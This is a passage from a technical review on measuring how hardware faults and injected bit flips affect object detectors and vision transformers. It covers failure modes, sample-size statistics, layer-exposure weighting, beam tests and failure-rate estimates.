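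This explanation is an inference, and several observations complicate it. RetinaNet has about 100,000 candidates and YOLOv3 has 6,300 to 22,700, depending on the image size, yet YOLOv3 produced far more ghosts, so the number of candidates cannot be decisive. The limit of 1,000 candidates per level does not explain the difference either, because RetinaNet averaged only 7 to 33 ghosts per corrupted image. YOLOv3's leaky ReLU may contribute, since it does not remove enormous negative values.

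An enormous feature value that reaches a softmax classifier can cause a ghost instead of a miss. Background is only one of 81 classes, so another class could easily have the largest weight for that feature. Faster R-CNN produced almost no ghosts, which suggests that such values rarely reached the classifier in regions that became proposals, or that the background class has unusual weights. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

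The choice of layers also favoured Faster R-CNN. The campaigns injected faults only into convolutions, which in YOLOv3 and RetinaNet include the layers that output the final scores and boxes. Faster R-CNN computes its final scores and boxes in fully connected layers, which received no faults. Qutub and colleagues say they excluded fully connected layers because these did not change much of the observed data, but they give no separate results for them.

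The type of fault affects the outcome even within one detector. In Passarello's simulations of GPU errors in YOLOv3, errors outside the detection blocks mostly caused missed objects, so faults in a one-stage detector do not always produce ghost objects.

A direct test would store the proposals from Faster R-CNN's fault-free run and substitute them in the faulty run. If the lost objects returned, the proposal stage caused the loss. The procedure of Miller and colleagues could sort the misses further. It compares each lost object with the proposals, the refined boxes and their scores:

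1. If no proposal overlaps the object sufficiently, the proposal stage failed.
2. If a proposal does but no refined box does, the coordinate stage failed.
3. If a refined box overlaps the object and has a sufficient score for the correct class, NMS removed it.
4. If only a wrong class has a sufficient score, the classifier confused two classes.
5. If no class has a sufficient score, the classifier mistook the object for background.

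### Faults in the output convention

Li and colleagues also injected two structural faults into the last layers of Faster R-CNN. One reordered the box outputs from $(x, y, w, h)$ to $(y, x, h, w)$. The other added 6 to the background bias, which raises every region's background logit by 6, as in the softmax example.

The reordered outputs change the coordinates but none of the scores. If a region needs $t_w = 0.3$ and $t_h = -0.2$, swapping them makes the box 39% too narrow and 65% too tall. The IoU with the correct box drops to about 0.44, even if the centre is right. If $t_w$ and $t_h$ are equal, the swap has no effect.

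The raised bias can push nearly every object below an application's score threshold before AP changes much. Li and colleagues tried additions of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and used the smallest that lowered AP by at least 15%. This was 6 in all three test cases, so an addition of 4 must have lowered AP by less than 15%. But an addition of 4 reduces a score of 0.90 to 0.14 if the rest of the probability belongs to the background. With a threshold of 0.5, only objects that originally scored above 0.98 would remain. AP changes little because it depends mainly on the order of the scores, which the shift barely alters as long as boxes stay above the detector's own low threshold.

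Li and colleagues' AI agents identified and exactly reversed both faults in all six runs, using four to seven of the 50 permitted model runs. Retraining the last layer on the labelled images restored less of the lost AP, a median of 67% for the raised bias and 9% for the reordered coordinates. The agents repaired only one of the nine detectors with faults in the backbone.

Both faults are easy to reverse once someone has identified them. The raised bias also left a trace in the stored numbers that two of the three agents found without using any labels. For a softmax classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss $L$, the gradient for the bias $\beta_k$ of class $k$ is

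$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax score of class $k$, $y$ is the correct class, and the last term is 1 for that class and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients over all classes add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the biases, and if they start near zero, their sum stays near zero. In the faulty detector, it was 6.03, and the excess was entirely in the background entry.

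The check does not need the original model or its activation statistics, which were unreliable in this detector. But it does not work for RetinaNet or YOLOv3, because they use separate sigmoids, whose gradients do not add up to zero. It also fails with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each gradient individually and are commonly used to train transformer detectors.

### Running time as a fault effect

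A fault can also delay the detections by letting more candidates pass the threshold. NMS compares candidates in pairs, and $n$ candidates of one class form up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 candidates and about 20 million if all 6,300 candidates of a small YOLOv3 image pass. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that NMS running time grows with the square of the number of candidates once that number exceeds a certain limit. In the implementation it describes, a GPU calculates the overlaps and a CPU removes the boxes, so every candidate also adds data transfer between them.

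Zhao and colleagues tested how the number of candidates affects an intact YOLOv8 on an NVIDIA T4 GPU. Raising the score threshold from 0.001 to 0.05, which leaves fewer candidates, shortened the main NMS step from 2.36 to 1.06 milliseconds and lowered AP from 52.9% to 51.2%. These times are short because few candidates in a normal image have high scores, but a fault can change how many do.

Sistla, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, showed that altering a few of a detector's parameters can greatly increase the number of candidates that reach NMS, and therefore the running time. They chose the parameters deliberately, so the result shows that such delays are possible, but not how often random faults cause them.

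IVMOD and AP do not measure delays. At 30 frames per second, a detector has about 33 milliseconds per image, so a correct list of boxes that arrives after 100 milliseconds describes a scene three frames old. Experimenters can detect such delays by recording each inference's candidate count and running time along with the boxes. Limits on the number of candidates, such as RetinaNet's 1,000 per level, also limit the delay from NMS. DETR-type detectors avoid this source of delay because they do not use NMS.

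## Comparing layers fairly: sample size, layer size and worst cases

Suppose 10,000 random faults in one layer of a detector change the detections 200 times, and 10,000 faults in another layer change them 230 times. Two equally vulnerable layers would differ by at least this much about one time in seven, so this is only weak evidence that the second layer is more vulnerable. And if the first layer has 200 times as many weights, it will cause far more failures in use, because it will receive far more faults. A fair ranking has to account for chance and layer size, and use the same eligible bits, images and definition of failure for every layer.

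### How many injections a comparison needs

Testing every possible fault is practical only for small networks. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023), Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues did this for ResNet-20, an image classifier with 268,346 weights. Each of a weight's 32 bits can stick at 0 or 1, so the network has 17,174,144 possible faults. Testing them all on 10,000 images took about 37 days.

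Most experimenters inject a random sample instead. The usual formula for its size comes from *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), a paper on integrated circuits:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error, and $p$ is the expected failure rate. The factor $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. At 95% confidence, about 95 of 100 such campaigns produce an interval that contains the true rate.

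Experimenters don't know $p$ in advance, so they often use 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. When $N$ is very large, the formula reduces to $t^2p(1-p)/e^2$. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 9,604 injections.

A small layer needs almost as many injections as a large one. A layer with 432 weights has 27,648 possible stuck-at faults and needs 7,128 injections for the same margin. The sample sizes for the small and large layers match the smallest and largest samples per layer in the Tiny YOLO experiment described earlier.

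After the campaign, the measured failure rate $\hat p$ gives the actual margin:

$$e = t\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 injections and a failure rate of 2%, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.27 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two layers is larger, because both rates are uncertain:

$$e_{\mathrm{diff}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

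For rates of 2.0% and 2.3%, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.40 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 points in four out of five campaigns would take about 37,000 injections per layer.

A margin of error that sounds strict can be too wide for ranking layers. Qutub and colleagues measured silent corruption rates between 0.4% and 4.2% for whole detectors, so a margin of one percentage point could hide most differences between layers. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give a more extreme example in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, where a margin of five percentage points around a rate of 0.16% allows anything from 0% to 5.16%.

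The iterative method starts with a small sample and uses the measured failure rate to calculate how many more faults to inject. For ResNet-20, it needed 980 injections on average to reach a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, compared with 16,625 when the assumed failure rate $p$ stays at 0.5. One campaign estimated a failure rate of 1.28% with a margin of 0.98 points, while the exhaustive test gave 1.16%. That estimate shows that failures are rare but is far too imprecise to rank layers. Reaching a margin of 0.1 points took about 70,000 injections.

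If no fault injected into a layer causes a failure, the margin formula gives zero, which is misleading because the true failure rate may be higher. A common rule sets the upper limit on that rate at $3/n$ with 95% confidence, where $n$ is the number of injections into the layer. This rule applies to the 22 layers of DeiT-base in which Liu and colleagues found no changed classifications. The limit for each of these layers is about 0.003% if every layer received 102,400 injections, or about 0.15% if the 102,400 injections were divided equally among all 50 layers.

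A sample large enough for the whole network can be far too small for a single layer. For ResNet-20, Ruospo and colleagues (2023) calculate that only 27 of 16,625 random faults would fall in the first layer. If 2% of the possible faults in that layer were harmful, the sample would have a 58% chance of missing all of them. Reaching the one-point margin in every layer takes 307,650 injections.

Some layer comparisons have used much smaller samples. Beyer and colleagues ran 100 bit-flip experiments per layer on two VGG image classifiers. On average, only about three of 100 random flips in 32-bit numbers hit the top exponent bit, so a few chance hits can change how the layers rank.

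### Repeated images and dozens of layers

The sample-size formula applies only if the outcomes are independent. In their campaigns, Qutub and colleagues injected 50,000 faults across 1,000 images, or about 50 per image. An image with several objects just above the score threshold can turn many different faults into failures, so outcomes from the same image are related.

If each image receives $m$ faults and outcomes on the same image have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 50 faults per image and an illustrative correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so 50,000 injections would provide about as much information as 25,000 independent ones.

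This problem can be worse for weight faults, because one fault may stay in place for many images. Ten weight faults tested on 1,000 images each produce 10,000 inferences but are still ten faults. There is a 73% chance that none of them hits the top exponent bit. Such a campaign would often produce a failure rate close to zero and occasionally one close to 10%. Ruospo and colleagues avoid this error by running each fault on the entire test set and counting faults, not inferences, as trials.

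Experimenters can calculate a realistic margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole images, or whole faults if each fault covers many images, and measuring how much the result varies. Testing all layers on the same images also helps, because a difficult image then affects every layer's result. Additional injections cannot compensate for too few images, because they do not show how the detector would respond to other scenes.

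Comparing many layers can also produce false differences. Syed and colleagues tested 48 attention layers in DINO-DETR, which form 1,128 pairs. If every layer had a true failure rate of 2%, campaigns with 10,000 independent injections per layer would typically measure rates from about 1.7% to 2.3%, and about 56 pairs would appear to differ at 95% confidence.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. For 1,128 pairs with rates near 2%, it raises the difference needed for significance between two layers from about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. A less demanding approach is to pick out suspicious layers in a first campaign, then inject new faults into only those layers.

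Repeating the measurement on another dataset can also help separate real patterns from chance. Syed and colleagues found similar layer profiles on three datasets, which is stronger evidence than any one profile alone, but only if each dataset had its own random faults. Reusing the same fault sites could reproduce the same sampling error in all three profiles.

### Stratified sampling and TreeFI

Most random flips hit bits that rarely cause failures. Stratified sampling reduces this waste by dividing the possible faults into groups and sampling each group separately. The idea predates neural-network testing. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) examines how to calculate estimates and confidence limits from such samples for fault-tolerant computers.

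If group $k$ contains a share $W_k$ of all possible faults and has a measured failure rate $\hat p_k$, the overall estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_k W_k\,\hat p_k$$

The margin is smallest when the number of injections in each group is proportional to $W_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. Larger groups and groups whose outcomes are harder to predict therefore receive more injections.

Suppose flips of the top exponent bit in a layer cause failures 60% of the time and flips of any other bit cause them 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.97%. With 10,000 random injections, about 312 hit the top bit and the margin of error is 0.27 points. The best allocation of those 10,000 injections puts a third of them in the top bit and shrinks the margin to 0.09 points. Random sampling would need about 92,000 injections to match that.

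Reporting the raw share of failures without the weights $W_k$ would make the layer look far too vulnerable. In this example, about 20% of the stratified injections cause failures, which is ten times the true rate.

Ruospo and colleagues (2023) divide faults by layer and bit position. They assign each position an expected failure rate based on how much a flip changes the weights on average, which reduces the required sample for ResNet-20 from 4.9 million to 207,837 injections. *TreeFI* also divides faults by the value of the number before the flip.

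The method works in five steps:

1. It records the distribution of fault-free values in each layer.
2. For each bit position, a regression tree splits this distribution into intervals in which a flip changes the value by a similar amount. This step needs no faulty runs.
3. It calculates how often values fall in each interval.
4. It gives each interval a risk score between 0 and 1 and uses the score in place of $p_k$ to allocate the injections.
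5. It combines the measured failure rates, weighted by how common each interval is.

In most activation tests, the risk score is 0.5 when the typical change is ten times the layer's largest fault-free value. Much smaller changes score near 0 and much larger ones near 1. The method injects few faults at either extreme because it treats the outcomes there as predictable.

The table compares the number of injections with the number used in the earlier data-aware method. Both methods had a target margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence for each combination of layer and bit position.

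| Network and fault type | Earlier method | *TreeFI* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, activations | 740,354 | 34,934 | 21.2× |
| RepVGG-A0, activations | 1,812,919 | 103,552 | 17.5× |
| DeiT-Small, activations | 1,749,489 | 24,254 | 72.1× |
| ResNet8, weights | 753,050 | 79,426 | 9.5× |
| RepVGG-A0, weights of 10 layers | 1,108,540 | 62,063 | 17.9× |
| DeiT-Tiny, weights of 6 layers | 310,446 | 48,465 | 6.4× |

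The average reduction was 44.9-fold for activation faults in five networks and 11.2-fold for weight faults in three. Weights vary less than activations, so dividing them by value gives a smaller reduction. For activation faults in ResNet8, the running time fell from 7 hours and 13 minutes to 28 minutes. The earlier method's requirements for activation faults in the DeiT models were calculated without running a full campaign, which would have taken too long.

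ResNet8 was small enough to test activation faults exhaustively, and the method's estimates for it stayed within the one-point error target. The method and the exhaustive test also identified the same bits and layers as most vulnerable. However, all the networks were image classifiers, and a fault counted as a failure when it changed the class label.

In a detector, the planned margin of error may be too narrow. In Passarello's tests on YOLOv3, only about 48% of out-of-range activations caused a critical error. A risk score close to 1 would imply that nearly all of them do, so the plan would include too few injections to measure the real rate. The weighted estimate would still be correct on average if every interval received some injections, but its margin of error could be much wider than planned. Calculating the margin from the measured outcomes would reveal this.

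### Failures per fault and failures per layer

The failure rate per fault shows how harmful one fault in a layer is. The number of failures a layer causes also depends on its exposure, the number of faults it receives.

The first convolution in a ResNet-50 backbone has 9,408 weights, and a 3 by 3 convolution in its last stage has 2,359,296. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of weight faults in the smaller layer and 1% in the larger one change the detections. If a million faults hit these weights at random, about 4,000 land in the smaller layer, and about 200 of those change the detections. The other 996,000 land in the larger layer, where about 10,000 change the detections.

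A fault in the first layer is five times as likely to cause a failure as one in the second, but the second layer causes about 50 times as many failures overall. Even if every fault in the first layer caused a failure, the second would still cause 2.5 times as many.

How a tool selects layers determines which of these quantities a combined failure rate reflects. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* describes an option that selects each layer in proportion to its number of weights or activations. With this option, the combined rate for the two layers would be about 1.0%, compared with 3% if the tool chose each layer equally often. Two studies could therefore publish very different rates for the same network even if both measured correctly.

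Exposure also depends on what the fault hits. The next table applies the same 5% and 1% failure rates to different fault types, for an image of 800 by 800 pixels.

| What a fault hits | First convolution | Late convolution | Layer that causes more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | 9,408 | 2.36 million | Late, by a factor of 50 |
| Stored activation | 10.2 million | 0.32 million | First, by a factor of 160 |
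| Multiply-accumulate operation | 1.51 billion | 1.47 billion | First, by a factor of 5 |

The early layer has few weights but applies them at many positions, so its feature map is much larger. In practice, failure rates would also differ between fault types. How long each number stays in memory matters too, since weights may stay for hours and activations only for milliseconds.

Liu and colleagues combine exposure and harm in one measure for layer $i$:

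$$V_i = V_{\mathrm{orig},i} \times P_{\mathrm{prop},i}$$

$V_{\mathrm{orig},i}$ is the relative probability that a fault originates in the layer, and $P_{\mathrm{prop},i}$ is the probability that the resulting error changes the network's output. *HarDNN* (2020) had multiplied the same two factors for individual feature maps in convolutional networks. Both papers estimate the first factor as a share of the network's multiply-accumulate operations. This estimate is reasonable if all operations are equally likely to fail and error-correcting codes protect the large memories, but it would be poor for faults in unprotected weight memory.

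The product also affects comparisons between whole models. A single fault caused a wrong output less often in DeiT-base (0.98%) than in DeiT-tiny (2.49%), but DeiT-base performs 13.9 times as many operations. If each operation is equally likely to fail, DeiT-base produces about 5.5 times as many wrong outputs per image.

One of the published exposure values looks doubtful. Liu and colleagues report that the layer that turns image patches into tokens has about 100 times the exposure of the layers in the transformer blocks. But in DeiT-base, this layer needs about 116 million multiply-accumulate operations, while each linear layer in a block needs roughly 116 to 465 million. Counting the linear layers' operations for only one image token would give a ratio close to the reported one. If that is the cause, the published ranking underweights the transformer blocks.

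### Random and deliberately chosen faults

Random injection estimates the average effect of a fault, but a single rare fault can be far more damaging. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested this by flipping the signs of weights selected by their estimated influence on the network.

The detector tests used Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline each object as well as draw a box around it, and YOLOv8-seg, a one-stage model that also outlines objects. All the chosen weights were in the backbones. The table shows box AP on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

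| Detector | Fault-free | One chosen flip | Two chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8-seg | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Most networks tolerate a flipped sign in most of their weights. Galil and colleagues tested 48 image classifiers and found that, for many of them, up to 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy.

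The first result is box AP for detectors, and the second is the share of ImageNet photographs that a classifier labels correctly. They show that which weight is flipped matters greatly, but they don't show how many random flips a Mask R-CNN backbone can withstand. Measuring that would require flipping the signs of randomly chosen weights in the same detector.

The AP values are not directly comparable with those of Qutub and colleagues either. Galil and colleagues kept the same faulty weights for the whole test set, so an AP of 0.01 means the detector was almost useless. Qutub and colleagues used random faults that changed between inferences, and in one of their tests AP fell sharply even though only 3.2% of the images had corrupted detections.

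AP also hides differences in how the detectors failed. In one picture of a dog, a single chosen flip left Mask R-CNN's outline of the dog largely intact but gave it the wrong class. YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and falsely detected a bird on its tail.

A random campaign is unlikely to find such a weight. A ResNet-50 backbone has about 23.5 million weights, or 750 million bits in FP32, so 10,000 random flips have about a one in 75,000 chance of hitting a particular bit. Even if 102,400 random flips in a single layer with 2.36 million weights were all harmless, the layer could still contain up to about 2,200 harmful bits at 95% confidence. A layer can therefore contain the network's most dangerous weight even if its average failure rate is among the lowest.

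For radiation and other accidental causes, the average rate weighted by exposure is the more useful measure, because where these faults occur does not depend on how important a weight is. An attacker who can alter memory can choose which bits to flip, so a low average rate does not limit the damage. In five families of image classifiers, Galil and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to chosen flips.

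## Agreement between software injection and real hardware faults

A software injector writes a wrong number directly into the network, whereas a real fault starts in a circuit and can vanish, spread to many values or crash the program before it reaches a weight or an activation. In experiments with YOLOv3, single-bit injection understated the share of critical errors measured under a neutron beam by a factor of up to nine.

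### From a particle to a wrong activation

A neutron that hits a chip can flip a stored bit or cause a brief current pulse in the logic. The pulse causes an error only if a memory element stores the disturbed signal. The wrong bit may be in a register, a cache or the control logic. The error disappears if the program overwrites the bit before using it. If an instruction uses the bit first, the result is wrong, and the threads that depend on that result write one or more wrong values into the layer's output.

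Each test method enters this chain at a different point.

| Method | Where the fault enters | Example of the cost | What the method leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam test | Anywhere in the irradiated chip | At least 24 hours of irradiation per network | Where the fault started |
| Gate-level simulation | One logic gate | Over 3 million simulator hours for 63 small programs | Complete detectors, because of the cost |
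| Microarchitecture simulation | One bit of a register file or cache | 1,258 machine-days for 11 programs | Most control logic and arithmetic circuits |
| Instruction-level injection | The result of one instruction | 10 machine-days for the same 11 programs | Caches, schedulers and unused registers |
| Layer-level injection | A stored weight or finished activation | A few milliseconds per inference | How the hardware produced the wrong value |

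Simulating a chip's registers and the logic between them would be too slow for testing a detector. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* cites an estimate that testing a single matrix-multiplication setup this way would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

Instruction-level injection is much faster but depends on software that must be updated for new GPUs. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) uses a custom injector for Hopper GPUs because NVBitFI's core library did not support the study's newer NVIDIA driver. The custom injector flips bits in the registers where tensor cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplication units, accumulate their sums.

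### Detectors in a neutron beam

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* provides the most direct comparison between injected and physical faults in detectors. The researchers irradiated two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla K40 (Kepler generation) and a Tesla V100 (Volta generation), at facilities in Britain and the United States. The K40 ran YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, and the V100 ran YOLOv3. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times the natural rate at sea level, but they kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that a run would rarely contain two faults.

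The researchers used a beam 2 centimetres wide on the K40 GPU to avoid hitting its separate memory chips. The V100's memory is too close to the processor for the beam to miss it, so they tested that GPU only with error-correcting codes (ECC) switched on. A watchdog program restarted the detector if it stopped responding, and a remote-controlled switch restarted the computer if it froze too.

Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruptions in every configuration. Faster R-CNN crashed or hung up to five times as often as YOLO, which the researchers attribute to its more frequent synchronisation between CPU and GPU. Layer-level injection cannot reproduce such failures because it only changes numbers in tensors.

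The beam results do not show which circuit a neutron hit. To learn more about the errors, the researchers also irradiated the GPUs while they ran matrix multiplications, which account for 70% to 86% of the operations in the tested networks. A single neutron usually corrupted several values in the output matrix, often in a line or a rectangular block. The researchers attribute the blocks to faults in scheduling or synchronising threads. ECC corrected many of the faults that corrupted single values or lines, so blocks made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

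By contrast, injecting single-bit errors into instruction results always corrupted exactly one matrix value. The researchers therefore extended NVBitFI to replace the results of all 32 threads in a warp with random numbers or zeros, and injected 2,000 faults of each type into YOLOv3. The table gives the percentage of silent corruptions that were critical. The approximate values were calculated from ratios in the paper.

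| Source of the faults | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| One random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values across a warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four injected types combined | about 24% | about 27% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The combined injections agree closely with the beam results, but this agreement depends on the mixture of the four fault types, and neutrons may not cause them equally often. The researchers also injected faults only while the network processed images on which the beam had caused critical errors, which may have raised the share of critical errors. The comparison strongly suggests that single flips in instruction results are too mild a model for GPU faults, but it does not establish the right mixture of fault types.

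### Wrong values from a damaged GPU

Permanent damage produces yet another distribution of errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated gates stuck at 0 or 1 in a GPU reduced to two streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that schedule and execute threads. About 25,000 combinations of a fault and a test program caused silent corruption, producing 600 million wrong output values in total.

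Half of the wrong values were zeros, and only 1% were NaN or infinite. In the rest, the exponent bits flipped least often. In a campaign that flips each of 32 bits equally often, by contrast, a few exponent flips cause nearly all the damage. A layer that often produces NaN under random bit flips may therefore do so much less often on a damaged GPU.

The damaged GPU also corrupts more values at once. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output, and the wrong values appeared at regular intervals in memory. Each fault in an arithmetic unit corrupted fewer values, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so receive most of the faults.

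The test programs may partly explain the zeros. Control faults often prevented a calculation from writing its result, which left the zeros that were already in the output memory. A detector normally reuses its memory, so the same fault could leave values from an earlier layer instead. No test has yet shown how that would affect the detections.

### Does software injection rank programs correctly?

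Software injection could give the wrong failure rates but still rank programs correctly. Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, tested this on 11 general GPU programs, including image processing, graph search and linear algebra. They compared two measures:

- The software vulnerability factor (SVF) is the probability that a wrong instruction result makes the program fail. The researchers measured it with NVBitFI on a Tesla V100.
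- The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is the probability that a flipped bit anywhere in a hardware structure does so. They measured it with gpuFI-4, a simulator that flips bits in register files, shared memory and caches, using a model of a similar GPU.

A failure in either case is a silent corruption, a crash or a timeout. Each campaign consisted of 3,000 single-bit flips.

The two measures ranked 23 of the 55 pairs of programs (42%) in opposite order. The 11 programs contain 23 kernels (functions that run on the GPU), and the measures ranked 109 of the 253 pairs of kernels (43%) in opposite order. If the rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would be reversed. With only 11 programs, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about one time in four. Some reversals may come from sampling error, because the count includes pairs with similar values.

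The choice of injection method can change which programs seem to need protection. Under instruction-level injection, about 74% of faults in the matrix program LUD caused silent corruption, which would make it an obvious candidate for protection. In the hardware simulation, however, its silent corruption rate was extremely low.

Yang and colleagues give two main reasons for the disagreement. First, instruction-level injection always hits a value that the program is using, whereas a particle can hit an empty register. A program that fills more of the register file therefore suffers more harmful faults. Second, caches can remove or preserve errors without involving any instruction. If the GPU discards a corrupted cache line and fetches the data again, the error disappears. If the line contains finished results, the GPU may write the error to memory without the program reading it.

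The second case also makes protection look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues ran every thread three times and took a majority vote, they saw almost no silent corruptions with instruction-level injection but still saw some in the hardware simulation.

The AVF, which Yang and colleagues call the ground truth, comes from a simulator, *gpuFI-4*, that does not model ECC or inject faults into instruction and constant caches (Sartzetakis, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, 2022). On a data-centre GPU with ECC, most of the single-bit flips behind the AVF would be harmless. The comparison therefore applies best to unprotected chips, and the ranking on a protected GPU could differ from both rankings compared here.

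### What this means for rankings of layers

Neither the beam study nor the comparison by Yang and colleagues ranked a detector's layers. The kernel results are the closest evidence, because a GPU runs each layer as one or more kernels. These results show that a layer's rank can depend on how it uses the hardware as well as on how its errors affect the bounding boxes.

Suppose injecting a wrong register value changes the detections 4% of the time in layer A and 2% of the time in layer B. Layer A occupies 20% of the register file for 1 millisecond, while layer B occupies 60% for 2 milliseconds. A fault in A is twice as likely to change the detections, but in real hardware B's registers receive six times as many faults, so B causes three times as many failures.

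Such reversals may be less common between two convolutions than between a graph search and a matrix calculation, because convolutions often run on similar kernels. They are more likely between layers of different types, such as a convolution and an attention layer, or when the GPU library uses different methods for two convolutions.

Measuring resource use would help identify which comparisons are reliable. In all 40 kernel pairs where one kernel had both a lower SVF and lower resource use, that kernel also had a lower AVF. When injection ranks one layer as less vulnerable than another, the ranking is therefore more credible if that layer also uses fewer registers and less cache. If it uses more of them, injection alone cannot determine which layer is more vulnerable.

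Layer-level injection is most realistic for a bit flip in a weight stored in unprotected memory, because injection makes the same change as the hardware fault. Layer rankings based on activation faults need more caution, because a hardware fault may corrupt one value, a line of values or a whole block in the same layer.

### Faults in a programmable chip

On some chips, a fault can change the circuit itself. In the programmable AMD Versal chip, for example, a flipped bit in the configuration memory can disconnect a signal or alter a calculation until the system rewrites the memory.

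Brown trained several sizes of YOLO to find aircraft in satellite images and ran them on the Versal's deep learning processing unit (DPU), a ready-made circuit for neural networks. At most 9% of faults caused hangs or silent corruption, and the share varied with the DPU's configuration and the size of the model. In a separate circuit that Brown designed without the DPU, 2.55% of faults had an effect.

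These percentages are of little use for judging individual layers. A DPU uses the same circuits for many layers, so one fault can corrupt all the layers that use the damaged part, or stop the chip before it outputs any boxes. Protecting the most sensitive layer's weights would not prevent either failure.

Brown also exposed the DPU to a proton beam to check the injection results. Howe (2026), in *Radiation Effects on the AMD Versal Running an Automatic Modulation Classification Model*, did the same with a network that classifies radio signals, after finding that 8.05% of injected faults caused failures. In the beam, silent corruptions were about 19 times as common as detectable errors. In the GPU tests, crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruptions, so which kind of error is more common depends on the chip and the program.

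Other chips give researchers even less access. *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit* (Badat, 2025) tested YOLOv7-tiny on an Intel Myriad X, which could be controlled only through its programming interface. Badat added a purpose-built single-layer network to trace how errors spread.

### Beam tests of transformers

As of October 2026, no beam test of a transformer detector seems to have been published. The available tests use image classifiers. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* combines more than 70 hours of neutron-beam experiments with over 600 hours of software fault simulation, covering 12 vision transformers on two NVIDIA GPU architectures.

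Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing layers in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*. They irradiated Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small accelerator that computes with 8-bit integers, while it ran six vision transformers. To locate the errors, they also tested partial models that contained only one type of block, such as the patch embedding, which turns image patches into tokens, or a transformer layer with attention and feed-forward parts.

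The transformer layer had the highest failure rate, but errors in the patch embedding were more likely to change the predicted class, so the ranking depended on whether the researchers counted all output errors or only critical errors. Models that used convolutions in the patch embedding had lower failure rates.

The same method could compare a detector's backbone, encoder and decoder in a radiation beam. The published results cannot replace such a test because they come from classifiers, which lack deformable attention, object queries and box outputs. The Edge TPU's input buffers also have no error protection, so its failure rates may not apply to a GPU with error-correcting codes (ECC).

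### From a probability to failures per hour

The probability that a fault causes a failure becomes a failure rate only when multiplied by the number of faults. Sartzetakis and colleagues use the formula

$$\mathrm{FIT} = r \times B \times P$$

where $r$ is the raw fault rate per bit in FIT (failures per billion hours), $B$ is the number of bits and $P$ is the probability that a flipped bit causes a failure. The total for a chip is the sum over all its structures.

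As an example, take YOLOv3 with about 62 million weights in FP32, or 1.98 billion bits, in unprotected memory. The assumed raw rate is 1.8 × 10^-6 FIT per bit, the value that Sartzetakis and colleagues use for on-chip memory in 12-nanometre GPUs. For $P$, take the 3.2% of images that a random weight fault silently corrupted in the KITTI experiment by Qutub and colleagues:

$$1.8\times10^{-6} \times 1.98\times10^{9} \times 0.032 \approx 114\ \mathrm{FIT}$$

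This is about one failure per 1,000 years for a detector that runs continuously. A fleet of a million cars that each drive one hour a day would have a failure about every nine days.

The result depends on its assumptions. The 20 FIT per megabit that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assumed is 11 times higher than the rate used here and would raise the result to about 1,270 FIT. Weights are also often stored in separate memory chips with a different raw rate. A flipped weight can affect many successive images, so the chance that it corrupts at least one of them is greater than the 3.2% for a single image.

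A beam test gives the failure rate without requiring a separate estimate for each hardware structure. To get failures per billion hours, researchers divide the number of failures by the neutrons received per square centimetre, then multiply by the natural rate at sea level, about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, and by a billion.

SECDED error-correcting codes (ECC) in memory would remove nearly all of the 114 FIT in the example, leaving only double flips in the same word. They would not remove faults in arithmetic and control circuits, which the example does not include. With ECC on, an estimate based only on flipped weights would therefore be close to zero even if the detector still failed regularly.

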